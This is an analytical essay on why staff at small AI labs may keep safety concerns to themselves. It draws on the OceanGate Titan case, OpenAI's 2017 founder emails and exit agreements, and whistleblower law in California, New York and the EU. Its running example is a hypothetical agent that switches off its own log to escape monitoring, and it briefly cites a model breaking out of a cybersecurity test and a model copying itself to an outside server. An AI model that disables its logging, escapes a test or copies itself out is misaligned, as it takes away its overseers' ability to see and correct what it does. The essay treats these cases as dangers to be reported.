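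The OceanGate staff best able to object, those with submersible or engineering experience, gradually resigned or lost their jobs, and contractors and volunteers took over much of the work as money ran short. In July 2022, eight dives before Titan imploded, passengers heard a loud bang as its second hull neared the surface at the end of Dive 80. A contractor passed on the passengers' concerns, along with her own about the navigation system. A director told her, "you don't have an explorer mindset", and OceanGate sent her home before her contract ended.

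Formal authority did little to help either. OceanGate's safety manual let a mission director cancel a dive, but the mission director worked for Rush. During a Titanic dive in July 2021, the mission director repeatedly ordered the release of a tray of weights so that Titan could surface. Rush overruled him because there was no spare tray, and proposed waiting on the seabed for up to 24 hours until a backup release corroded through. Rush relented only after the crew dropped the weights while keeping the tray. OceanGate's staff had already noted, in a near-miss report on a 2015 test dive of an earlier submersible, that Rush's position, with important guests present, had created pressure to "get it done".

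#### Help that did not come

After his dismissal, Lochridge sent his inspection report to the whistleblower office of OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency. In OSHA's *OceanGate manned submersible Cyclops 2* (2018), an email chain from that February, an official called the matter a "new and fairly complex case" and offered to hold back other assignments where possible. OSHA told Lochridge that the case was urgent and forwarded his concerns to the Coast Guard, according to the BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*. In March, OceanGate asked him to drop the complaint and demanded $10,000 for legal costs. In July, it sued Lochridge and his wife.

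An OSHA investigator later told the US Coast Guard that the lawsuit had been a "big red flag", but he had a backlog and never began the investigation. Washington State had no law against lawsuits meant to intimidate critics, because its supreme court had struck down the old one in 2015 and the state didn't replace it until 2021. Lochridge withdrew his complaint on December 13, 2018, citing the emotional toll and the lack of progress. The day before, Rush had taken Titan down to 3,939 meters alone. OSHA sent the Coast Guard one spreadsheet that listed the case as open and then another that listed it as settled, and nobody at the Coast Guard acted on it.

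Outside experts also failed to persuade Rush. In 2018, more than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter urging him to follow the industry's safety practices. He called the person who initiated the letter to discuss it, but continued as before.

The Coast Guard believes that early government action might have led OceanGate to seek regulatory approval or abandon the Titanic dives. That is a reasonable guess, but the investigators already knew the outcome, and hindsight can make earlier meetings look decisive. Lochridge's warnings also concerned the first hull, and the one that imploded was the second. Heeding him in 2018 would not necessarily have prevented that failure, though OceanGate might have built the second hull more carefully. OceanGate made only 11 test dives with the second hull, none deeper than 170 meters, before taking passengers to 3,840 meters.

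The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the Titan's implosion on faulty engineering, as reported in AP's *NTSB's final report on implosion of Titan submersible headed to Titanic wreckage* (2025). The Coast Guard also put engineering first, but its eight primary causes included OceanGate's use of firings and threats of firing to discourage safety concerns. Lochridge lost even though he could point to a physical object. OceanGate was not an AI lab, and the case may understate the difficulty of raising safety concerns in AI, because a flaw in a model's behavior is harder to show than a crack in a hull.

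### What two OpenAI co-founders had left unsaid

There is a similar record from an AI organization, though the people who had kept quiet were themselves founders. In 2017 OpenAI was still a small nonprofit. Its leaders had concluded that building AGI, an AI system with roughly the full range of human abilities, would require billions of dollars of computing. They were negotiating over a for-profit arm, which Elon Musk wanted to control. On September 20, co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman emailed Musk and Sam Altman under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email from the court record of Musk's later lawsuit.

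The two men had withheld a different concern from each recipient. They told Musk that the proposed structure could give him absolute personal control over AGI. He had said he didn't want this, but his conduct in the negotiation had convinced them that control mattered a great deal to him. They told Altman that they had been unable to fully trust his judgment during the talks. They didn't understand why he wanted the CEO title so much, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. Altman's critics had particular reason to notice this passage when the emails came out, since Sutskever had joined the board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023, and Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* led with it.

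"We didn't raise them because we were afraid to," Sutskever and Brockman wrote of their concerns. They feared damaging the relationship and losing the other men's respect and partnership. These were personal losses, and nobody had to threaten them with dismissal to keep them quiet. They had even been willing to make themselves easy to fire.

They also named two other causes, which involve less fear. One was money, since they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years guide them and had not pressed the question of control because their equity seemed good enough. The other was a kind of modesty, since thinking hard about who would control a successful AGI had seemed "hubristic" and they had not properly done it. Strictly speaking, they had not kept silent about this concern, because they had not yet formed it. Staff at a tiny lab could easily make the same mistake, because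 they would feel foolish worrying about the power of a system that barely works.

Four things seem to have helped them speak. They were about to make a final commitment, so waiting longer meant accepting the structure. They wrote together, so neither had to object alone. They had also watched Altman resist Musk over control while they, by their own account, were ready to avoid the issue. And they had come to believe that the partnership would certainly fail if they stayed quiet, so they had much less reason to protect it.

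A proposed non-solicit agreement, which usually stops people from recruiting their colleagues elsewhere, may also have contributed. In the court's copy of the email, Sutskever and Brockman realized their mistake while considering a commitment "given" that agreement. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of the released messages, noticed that OpenAI's published copy has "even" instead. "Given" suggests that the agreement prompted their doubts, while "even" suggests that they had been ready to accept it along with everything else.

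Their email also gives a good reason not to rely on unhappy staff being able to leave. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that this would stop being true once the company was on track to build AGI, because the company would then matter more than any individual. In Hirschman's terms, the threat of exit would stop being effective just when they most needed it.

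Musk's response justified some of their fear. According to the time stamps, he replied nine minutes later, "Discussions are over", and refused to keep funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. But according to notes quoted in *OpenAI Email Archives*, he had lost a lot of trust in the two men, found their messages inconsistent and at times childish, and wanted ten days away to think. Musk never got the control that worried them, so the objection may have achieved its main purpose, though it considerably strained their relationships with Musk and Altman.

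This letter is unusually good evidence of silence, because Sutskever and Brockman described their own within a day of recognizing it, with no researcher asking leading questions. But they wrote it in the middle of a negotiation, and its confessions may have been partly tactical. The emails became public through a lawsuit in which each side had reasons to quote selectively. At the trial in 2026, Altman testified that Musk had wanted his control of OpenAI to pass to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. Musk's court filing said he had insisted that OpenAI remain essentially philanthropic. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* contrasts this with notes from a September 2017 call, in which he asked how to turn the nonprofit into some kind of corporation that would still be "essentially" philanthropic.

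The concern was about who would control the company, not about a failed safety test. Musk also needed these two men, as he would not have needed a junior researcher, who would have less to bargain with but might also have a less personal relationship to lose.

### The founder who can act at once

A serious argument for founder control is that a founder who cares about safety can hear a concern at nine in the morning and stop the launch by ten. A committee has to find a date, read the papers and agree, and its members may each assume that somebody else will take responsibility. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which switches off its log ten times a day, is already on sale. The fault could occur 70 times before a safety committee that meets weekly discusses it.

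The OceanGate case partly supports this argument, because the public agencies were slow. OSHA had ten months and never started. The research also suggests that hierarchy has some benefits. Tost and colleagues expected a commanding leader to do better in a crisis, when there is no time to consult everyone, and to do less harm when the leader knows far more than the team. More hierarchical Himalayan expeditions also got more people to the summit. Eric Anicich told the German broadcaster DW that strong leadership will always matter in mountaineering because coordination is so important.

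All of this assumes that the concern has already reached the founder. Suppose a lab's staff have 100 serious concerns over several years. A dominant but conscientious founder hears 20 of them and acts on 18. A slow committee hears 60 and acts on half, which is 30. With these invented numbers, the founder would have to hear at least 34 to act on more than the committee does. The founder's speed might make up the difference if most of the harm came in the first few hours, but not if the concerns the founder never heard were the worst ones.

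Staff may not bring their worries even to a founder who cares about safety. They have to be able to see that the founder cares, which is hard when the founder talks for 20 minutes out of 30. Sincerity can also make a founder more certain. Rush said diving in Titan was one of the safest things he would ever do, and he was aboard when it imploded.

Deciding quickly matters mostly when a launch has to be stopped. A lab could let the founder halt a launch alone but require a second person's agreement to go ahead. The founder could still respond quickly to a real emergency, though the second person would sometimes block a launch that the founder was right to want. The second person would need protection from being fired by the founder, which OceanGate's mission directors never had.

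## What small size changes: anonymity, independent recipients and legal cover

An employee of a large company who doesn't trust her manager can usually report a concern anonymously to a compliance office, or go to someone the manager doesn't control. A 15-person lab seldom offers either option, and some of the laws that might protect its employees apply only to employers above a certain size, measured in workers, revenue or computing power.

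### How many people could have written the note

The anonymity of an unsigned report depends on how many people knew the facts in it, not on how many people work at the organization. Suppose three people in a 12-person lab saw a worrying test result, and one of them leaves the founder an anonymous note. If the founder knows who saw the result but has no other clue, the chance of guessing the author is one in three. If 60 people in a 3,000-person company saw it, the chance is one in 60. The author is much harder to identify in the company, even though only 2 percent of its staff saw the result, compared with 25 percent of the lab's.

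Founders usually have other clues. Suppose one of the three asked an awkward question about monitoring last month, and the founder therefore thinks her four times as likely as either colleague to be the author. Her share of the suspicion rises from one in three to two in three. In the large company, the same clue would put her share at 4 in 63, or about 6 percent. Timing and file-access records narrow the list of suspects further, and a founder who reads everyone's messages every day may recognize the author's writing style.

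The invented researcher put her chance of punishment at 15 percent, and would have needed it to be below 5 percent for speaking to make sense. Suppose she sends an unsigned note that either of two colleagues could equally well have written, and the founder picks a suspect at random from the three. Her risk falls to 5 percent, the point where speaking and staying silent are equally good choices for her. With 60 possible authors it would be 0.25 percent. But an unsigned note tends to persuade less than a conversation, because the founder can't ask its author anything. If anonymity halved her chance of changing the decision, from 20 to 10 percent, she would need more than six possible authors, but she is the only one, since nobody else runs those tests.

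A wrong guess also harms someone who wrote nothing. If three people could have written the concern, a random guess will be wrong two times in three. A fifth of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees had kept quiet partly to avoid harming or embarrassing another person. The founder could also shut all three out of the next project, which would be hard to do to 60 people.

She could make the note vaguer. "Some of us are uneasy about monitoring" could come from anyone, but the founder can't do much with it. A more useful note, such as "The agent switched off its log in 6 of 200 runs", would make her the obvious source. A lab could ease this conflict by automatically sending raw test logs to everyone, so that any of the 14 people other than the founder could have seen the six runs. That would help only if several of them read the logs, and a lab that keeps each project secret from staff on the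 others would have to give up some of that secrecy.

### When every route leads to the founder

In a large company, different people normally approve launches, handle complaints about managers and have the power to dismiss the chief executive. In a small lab, the founder may be the researcher's manager, the head of personnel, the only active board member and the subject of her complaint. A co-founder may be available, but often has as much money and reputation at stake in the launch. Investors have leverage over the founder, but the researcher may never have met them, and they may want the launch more than anyone else.

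Standard advice on handling complaints is hard to follow at a small lab. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, recommends that investigators who know a reporter's identity keep it to themselves, and that the investigating team include people with AI expertise. At a lab of 15, the investigator with AI expertise is probably the founder. California's new AI law requires the biggest developers to pass anonymous reports to their officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses. If a small lab whose founder is its only officer and director voluntarily adopted that rule, nobody would receive a report that accused the founder.

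Small firms do have an advantage in direct access. A founder would need seven hours a week to give each of 14 employees half an hour, while the head of a 3,000-person company would need about 1,500. The researcher can show the founder the six runs within a minute of finding them, without learning a procedure first and before a manager or compliance officer has softened the account.

There is fairly little research on firm size and voice, but it gives this advantage some support. The British government's periodic workplace surveys have generally found fewer formal arrangements for consulting staff in small firms, yet employees there tend to rate managers as better at seeking and responding to their views. These surveys mostly cover ordinary matters such as changes to the work, so they provide little evidence about whether employees would tell an owner that the company's main product may be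 unsafe. People who get on badly with the owner of a small firm may also leave sooner, which would make the remaining staff look more content.

Staff with good access to a founder could still keep serious concerns to themselves. A founder who is always around may strengthen their belief that they can influence decisions, but Sherf and colleagues linked silence mainly to feeling unsafe, and sitting close to someone who controls their jobs does not obviously make staff feel safer. No study seems to have tested this in AI labs.

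### Which laws apply

When nobody inside the organization can overrule the founder, the others who can receive a researcher's safety concern are mostly public authorities, and her legal protection depends on where she works. The table covers the main laws and one bill. A size limit can apply to protection from retaliation, to the employer's duty to set up a reporting channel, or to both.

| Law | Employers whose staff it protects | Covers a danger that breaks no law? | Position in late 2026 |
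|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Only if catastrophic | In force |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Any size | No | In force |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Any size | Yes, if substantial and specific | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Has no whistleblower protection of its own | No | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Any size; internal channel required from 50 workers | Generally no | In force |
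| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Any size | Yes, if the employer failed to respond appropriately | Proposed |

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect the following January. Its whistleblower rules apply to a "frontier developer", which the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Reaching that threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours on chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or around $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

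Most 15-person labs will never spend that much on one model, but headcount is a poor guide to which labs could. Safe Superintelligence had about ten employees when it raised $1 billion, which could in principle have paid for several such runs. The definition counts computing that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a startup that adapts another company's large model would probably fall outside it.

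The second threshold is revenue: a "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only these companies must provide an anonymous internal channel and send the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation. A tiny lab with a billion dollars of investment and no product can therefore be a frontier developer without being a "large" one. Its staff would be protected from retaliation but have no right to an anonymous channel. If a big technology company controlled the lab, the parent's revenue would count and could bring the total above $500 million.

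Even at a frontier developer, the special protection applies only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for dangerous behavior would probably qualify, but the engineer who knew about the agent's new administrator rights might not.

A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk". That risk must be a foreseeable one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

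- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

A fall in the value of the company's shares does not count as property damage.

The employee needs reasonable cause for her belief, not proof. She may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. In a small lab, the last two categories will often include only the founder, or no one. The list does not include investors, journalists or outside safety researchers.

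If the lab then punishes her, she has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. She can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the court must consider how the retaliation may frighten other employees. That requirement suits a small lab, where all 14 of her colleagues will quickly learn what happened to her.

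Earlier versions of the bill covered more companies and workers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists changes that lawmakers made to meet opposition. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the computing threshold and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. "Illusion" is a fair description for nearly everyone at a small developer, but it is too strong for a safety tester at a big one, who gains a good deal of protection. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

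California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, has no computing or revenue threshold. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the statute protects public and private employees who report a violation of federal, state or local law, either to a government agency or within the company. The statute also forbids company policies that would prevent such reports. The attorney general runs a hotline for them and must keep the caller's identity confidential during the first review. For the invented researcher, an official's question to the lab about its missing logs might be enough to reveal who called.

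The statute covers only lawbreaking, and an AI system can be dangerous without being illegal. Bullock and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, responded to a draft report by experts whom Newsom had asked for advice on AI policy. They read the draft as suggesting that people who report lawful but risky conduct should be protected only when the conduct violates company policy. They warned that this would discourage companies from adopting strong safety policies. Such a rule would also fail to protect people who report this conduct at a small lab with no written safety policy. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), instead invited lawmakers to consider protecting good-faith reports about a broader range of activities.

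### New York and the federal proposals

New York's general whistleblower law is better suited to AI safety concerns than California's. Labor Law section 740 protects employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it breaks no law. It also covers former employees and independent contractors. But an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, and in a 15-person lab that would usually mean telling the founder. The exceptions include cases where the danger is imminent and serious, or where the employee reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows about the problem and will not correct it.

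The state's better-known AI law, the RAISE Act, adds little to this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. It imposes safety and incident-reporting duties on developers of the largest models and leaves whistleblower protection to existing law. It will help employees mainly by creating more legal duties whose violation they can report, though few of those duties will fall on a small lab. New York does offer a recipient independent of the lab. In September 2026, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), the state attorney general asked AI workers to send information through a secure portal that accepts anonymous complaints.

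No federal statute specifically protects AI employees who warn of a danger. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. The article names New York as the only state whose law protects more than reports of illegality, but Bullock and Arnold cite an Illinois statute that protects good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger.

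The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, would cover even the smallest lab, because it applies to any employer engaged in commerce that pays someone for work. It would protect employees, former staff and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger". They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, or someone inside the company with the power to act. No contract could waive these rights or force disputes over them into arbitration.

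A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Under that rule, OceanGate's David Lochridge could have taken his complaint to federal court after about six months, if he could still afford a lawyer. A worker who won would get their job back, double their lost pay with interest, and compensation.

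The phrase about failing to respond appropriately could cause problems in a small lab. It has no precedent in federal whistleblower law, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis published by AIWI. An employee might have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and an employer could point to any response, however superficial. Suppose the hypothetical founder orders 20 more test runs. A fault that appears in 3 percent of runs has a 54 percent chance of appearing in none of them. The founder could then say that the lab had investigated and found nothing.

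Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase. They would also extend the bill to violations of state AI laws and to outside evaluators who test a developer's model. Covering evaluators would help the staff of small testing organizations, who may see a dangerous result before anyone at the developer admits to it. They also propose fining employers up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue, which would do little to deter a lab with no revenue. Their proposed penalties for individuals, up to $10,000 in civil fines and possible imprisonment for willful retaliation, would be a more credible threat to a founder who makes every decision personally.

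In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still campaigning for the original bill in mid-October. If that bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Congress could also weaken state protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House proposal, the Great American AI Act, that would override state AI laws for three years but includes its own whistleblower protections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft from September that would also override state AI laws. By its own terms, SB 53 gives way to conflicting federal law, so whether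 it still applied would depend on the final wording of the federal law. California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 look safer because they are general employment laws.

### The European Union

National laws implementing the EU's Whistleblower Directive require private employers with 50 or more workers to set up an internal reporting channel, so a typical 15-person AI lab has no such duty. Some employers, such as those in financial services, must have a channel at any size, and a member state may extend the duty to other small firms after assessing the risks.

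The directive protects workers from retaliation even at companies with fewer than 50 workers. They can report to the national authority without first telling their employer. The directive also protects contractors, trainees, volunteers, job applicants and shareholders. An employer that dismisses someone who has reported must show that it had other grounds. A confidentiality agreement cannot make a whistleblower liable for revealing information that she reasonably believed was necessary to expose a breach.

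Her report must still concern an actual or likely breach of EU law in a field the directive covers, such as product safety, consumer protection, personal data or network security. "Breach" includes conduct that respects the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose, so she can report a little more than strictly illegal conduct. Some countries go further. Irish law, for example, protects workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety, even if it breaks no rule.

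The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends the directive's protection to people who report violations of the act. Under the act's timetable, this extension applied from August 2, 2026. The act also gives people a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, as Bommasani and colleagues note. For general-purpose models, the main supervisor is the European Commission's AI Office. In November 2025 it opened an online tool that accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the sender is. The sender may still be identifiable, however, if only a few people saw the result being reported.

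The AI Act leaves another gap that matters for young labs, because most of it doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. A lab that spends three years training a powerful model without releasing it might therefore infringe almost nothing in the act, even if its staff are very worried about the work.

There is a fair argument for size thresholds, because confidential channels cost money to run. Bommasani and colleagues point out that each extension of coverage can require new reporting systems. A lab of 15 people might also be unable to provide the anonymity it promised. But a ban on retaliation costs an employer very little unless it retaliates. The EU threshold exempts small firms from running a channel but not from the ban on retaliation. SB 53 exempts labs below its computing threshold from both, which is harder to justify.

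### The same six runs in California and the EU

Suppose the invented lab is in San Francisco and has built its agent on another company's model. It has used far too little computing power to fall under SB 53. The researcher believes an agent that switches off its own log is dangerous, but she knows of no law against selling one. She can tell the founder or write to the attorney general, but section 1102.5 does not protect her if she reports only a danger.

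Her legal position is stronger if she can connect the danger to lawbreaking. For example, the lab's sales material might promise customers a complete record of what the agent does, and the founder might plan to keep using that material after seeing her results. She may then have reasonable cause to believe that the lab is deceiving its customers, which California's consumer law forbids. Section 1102.5 would protect her if she reported this to the founder or to a government agency.

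To get this protection, she has to say "I think you are breaking the law" rather than "I think we should look at these six runs". A founder who could have accepted the suggestion as ordinary science may hear the accusation as a threat. The statute could therefore make punishment more likely, even if it reduces the harm punishment would do to her.

If the same 15 people had raised a billion dollars and were training their own model above the SB 53 threshold, she would probably be a covered employee. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count as a critical safety incident, which the lab must report to the state within 15 days. But the behavior must have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Six disabled logs in an email agent may not meet that standard. Her case would be stronger if the model had also tried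 to copy itself to an outside server, because losing control of it could then plausibly lead to a disaster on the scale the law describes.

If the lab were in an EU country whose law follows the directive without going beyond it, it would not need an internal channel, because it has only 15 workers. The agent reads customers' email and files, and EU data-protection law requires companies to secure personal data in proportion to the risk. Because the agent can erase the evidence of what it did with those files, the researcher would have reasonable grounds to report a likely breach, even before the launch. She could report it to the national whistleblowing authority or, in many countries, directly to the data-protection regulator. The AI Office would be the wrong recipient unless her concern was about the general-purpose model underneath the agent.

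She is better protected there than in San Francisco mainly because EU law regulates more of what the lab does, so a dangerous product is more likely to be illegal. If the lab had released nothing and she worried that a future model might learn to hide its mistakes, she would have little more protection than her Californian counterpart.

Neither researcher can use these laws to stop the launch. An EU authority normally has three months to tell her what it has done about her report, and the founder has promised investors a launch next week.

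## How equity, exit contracts and concentrated funding raise the cost of speaking

The hypothetical researcher expected to lose $200,000 if she was punished, much of it in unvested shares. Young companies are short of cash, so they often supplement modest salaries with equity. That equity also gives the founder leverage over employees, which can continue after they leave.

### How start-up pay works

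Early employees usually receive options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price the company fixes when it grants them. If the shares rise in value, the employee gains the difference. Options typically vest, or become the employee's to use, over four years, with a quarter vesting on the first anniversary and the rest monthly after that. Someone who leaves loses any unvested options and often has only 90 days to buy shares with the vested ones.

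An employee who buys shares in a private company may wait years for a chance to sell them, as Vox explained in a May 2024 report on OpenAI. Some large private companies hold tender offers, which are organized sales that let current and former employees sell some of their shares. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the amount that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out at $14 billion. A 15-person lab may never hold a tender offer.

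A dominant founder can therefore decide several things that determine what an employee's options are worth to her:

- whether she still works there on the next vesting date
- whether she gets further options as the company grows
- whether she gets more than 90 days to buy her shares if she leaves
- whether she can take part in a tender offer

### What the researcher has at stake

Suppose the researcher joined 18 months ago on a salary of $180,000, with options on 50,000 of the lab's 10 million shares at $2 each. Investors have just paid $20 a share, which values the lab at $200 million.

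| | Vested | Not yet vested |
|---|---|---|
| Options | 18,750 | 31,250 |
| Gain on paper at $20 a share | $337,500 | $562,500 |
| If the founder fires her | 90 days to buy the shares | Lost at once |

Her options are worth $900,000 on paper, or five years' salary. Each extra month at the lab adds $18,750 of vested gains, more than her $15,000 monthly salary, so she always has a financial reason to put off raising a difficult subject for another month.

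If the founder fires her, she needs $37,500 to buy her vested shares, and she may owe tax immediately. Suppose she has the kind of option that the US taxes when she buys the shares, and their official valuation for tax purposes is $8 each, well below what investors paid. She would owe tax on a gain of $112,500, or about $39,000 at 35 percent. In total, she would need nearly $77,000 within 90 days for shares that she can't sell and that may end up worthless. If she has $60,000 in savings, she may have to give up some of the shares she has already earned.

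She knows that most start-ups disappoint. If she gives the shares a one-in-four chance of ever reaching $20, and otherwise counts them as worthless, her unvested options are worth about $141,000 to her. That is most of the $200,000 she weighed against speaking up. A new employer would probably give her shares too, so her loss could be smaller, but a bad reference from the founder might make that job harder to get.

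Her colleagues also have stock options, so an objection that delays the launch threatens their money as well as the founder's. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that this influenced OpenAI's staff in November 2023, when most of them threatened to quit unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. Their equity stood to be worth millions if OpenAI remained a commercial start-up. They may also have liked Altman or distrusted a board that barely explained itself, and the threat alone doesn't show which reason mattered most.

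### What OpenAI made departing staff sign

Vested equity normally belongs to the employee for good, so someone who has left can criticize the company without losing it. On May 17, 2024, however, Piper (2024) revealed in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI's exit agreements included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade former employees to criticize the company. They also could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars.

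OpenAI, valued at about $80 billion, was no longer a small lab. But its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told employees that the equity provision dated from 2019, when the company had around a hundred staff. Lawyers often write such terms when a company is young, and they can stay in the paperwork as it grows.

Five days later, Vox published a second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, on how the pressure worked. A termination letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested equity, but at least two employees received papers that expired after only seven days. When one of them asked for two more weeks to review the papers, an OpenAI representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

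After another former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. Being excluded was almost as serious for someone with no other way to sell. It would also have let OpenAI say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's shares. The founding documents of the company that held OpenAI's equity gave it complete discretion over who could sell, and let it reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero.

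Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team, quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement, although he expected to lose equity that he estimated at 85 percent or more of his family's net worth. He was still not entirely free to speak, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him. William Saunders, a safety researcher who had resigned in February, signed the exit agreement to keep the right to sell his shares.

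### Why a promise did not end the fear

On May 18, Altman apologized on social media. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then found his signature on the holding company's documents, dated April 10, 2023. Kwon had signed a termination letter that stated the threat plainly. Altman's signature shows that he had formally approved the power to take the equity. It doesn't prove that he was lying, because executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read.

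In a May 23 memo, OpenAI promised former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). So Kokotajlo had apparently not given up his shares after all. OpenAI also dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the employee. In the memo, OpenAI acknowledged that people might have been told to sign to keep their equity. Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements* quotes this from CNBC's copy.

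Outsiders could not easily check how many people OpenAI had released. *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, raised the possibility that prominent safety researchers had not received the message, and *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release. Neither had direct evidence that OpenAI had left anyone out. But because anyone still under the original terms could not have said so, outsiders could not tell what former employees' silence meant.

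OpenAI had told Saunders that it did not intend to enforce his agreement, but in June he told TIME that by giving the interview he might never be able to access equity worth millions. OpenAI said that it had historically let former employees sell at the same price wherever they worked and did not expect that to change, but Vox noted that the company had not promised to let its critics take part in future sales.

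The letters and emails show that OpenAI threatened people's equity, though there is no known case in which it carried out the threat. The lack of a known case matters for judging the company's conduct, but much less for explaining silence, since former employees had to decide whether to speak without knowing if OpenAI would follow through.

### The right-to-warn letter

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They argued that companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that the public does not, and that confidentiality agreements prevented employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company that might be ignoring them. The letter asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

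1. Don't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't withhold vested money from critics.
2. Give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which people can also raise their concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
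4. Don't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders distinguished trade secrets, which a rival could use to copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. He argued that a company can protect its trade secrets without hiding all of its other confidential information.

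Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI. All four current employees signed anonymously, while five of the seven former employees gave their names. The current employees still had unvested equity and jobs to lose, but with so few people this pattern is only suggestive.

Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected that safety work depends on colleagues trusting one another to keep confidences, and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". The objection is serious because engineers who expect the safety team to go public may stop showing it their worst results. A concern then fails at the first step of the path, since nobody who would worry sees the problem. But the fourth principle covers public disclosure only after other routes have failed, so a company could avoid most of this risk by providing a route that works.

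Platformer complained that the signatories offered few details. In an accompanying New York Times story, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer acknowledged that the signatories' contracts might explain the lack of detail. Readers therefore can't easily tell from the letter whether the signatories had nothing more to reveal or were forbidden to reveal it.

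The first and fourth principles are the easiest for a 15-person lab to adopt, because they require only that the founder refrain from doing something. The lab could not meet the second principle by itself, because an anonymous note about the six runs would still point to the one person who ran the tests.

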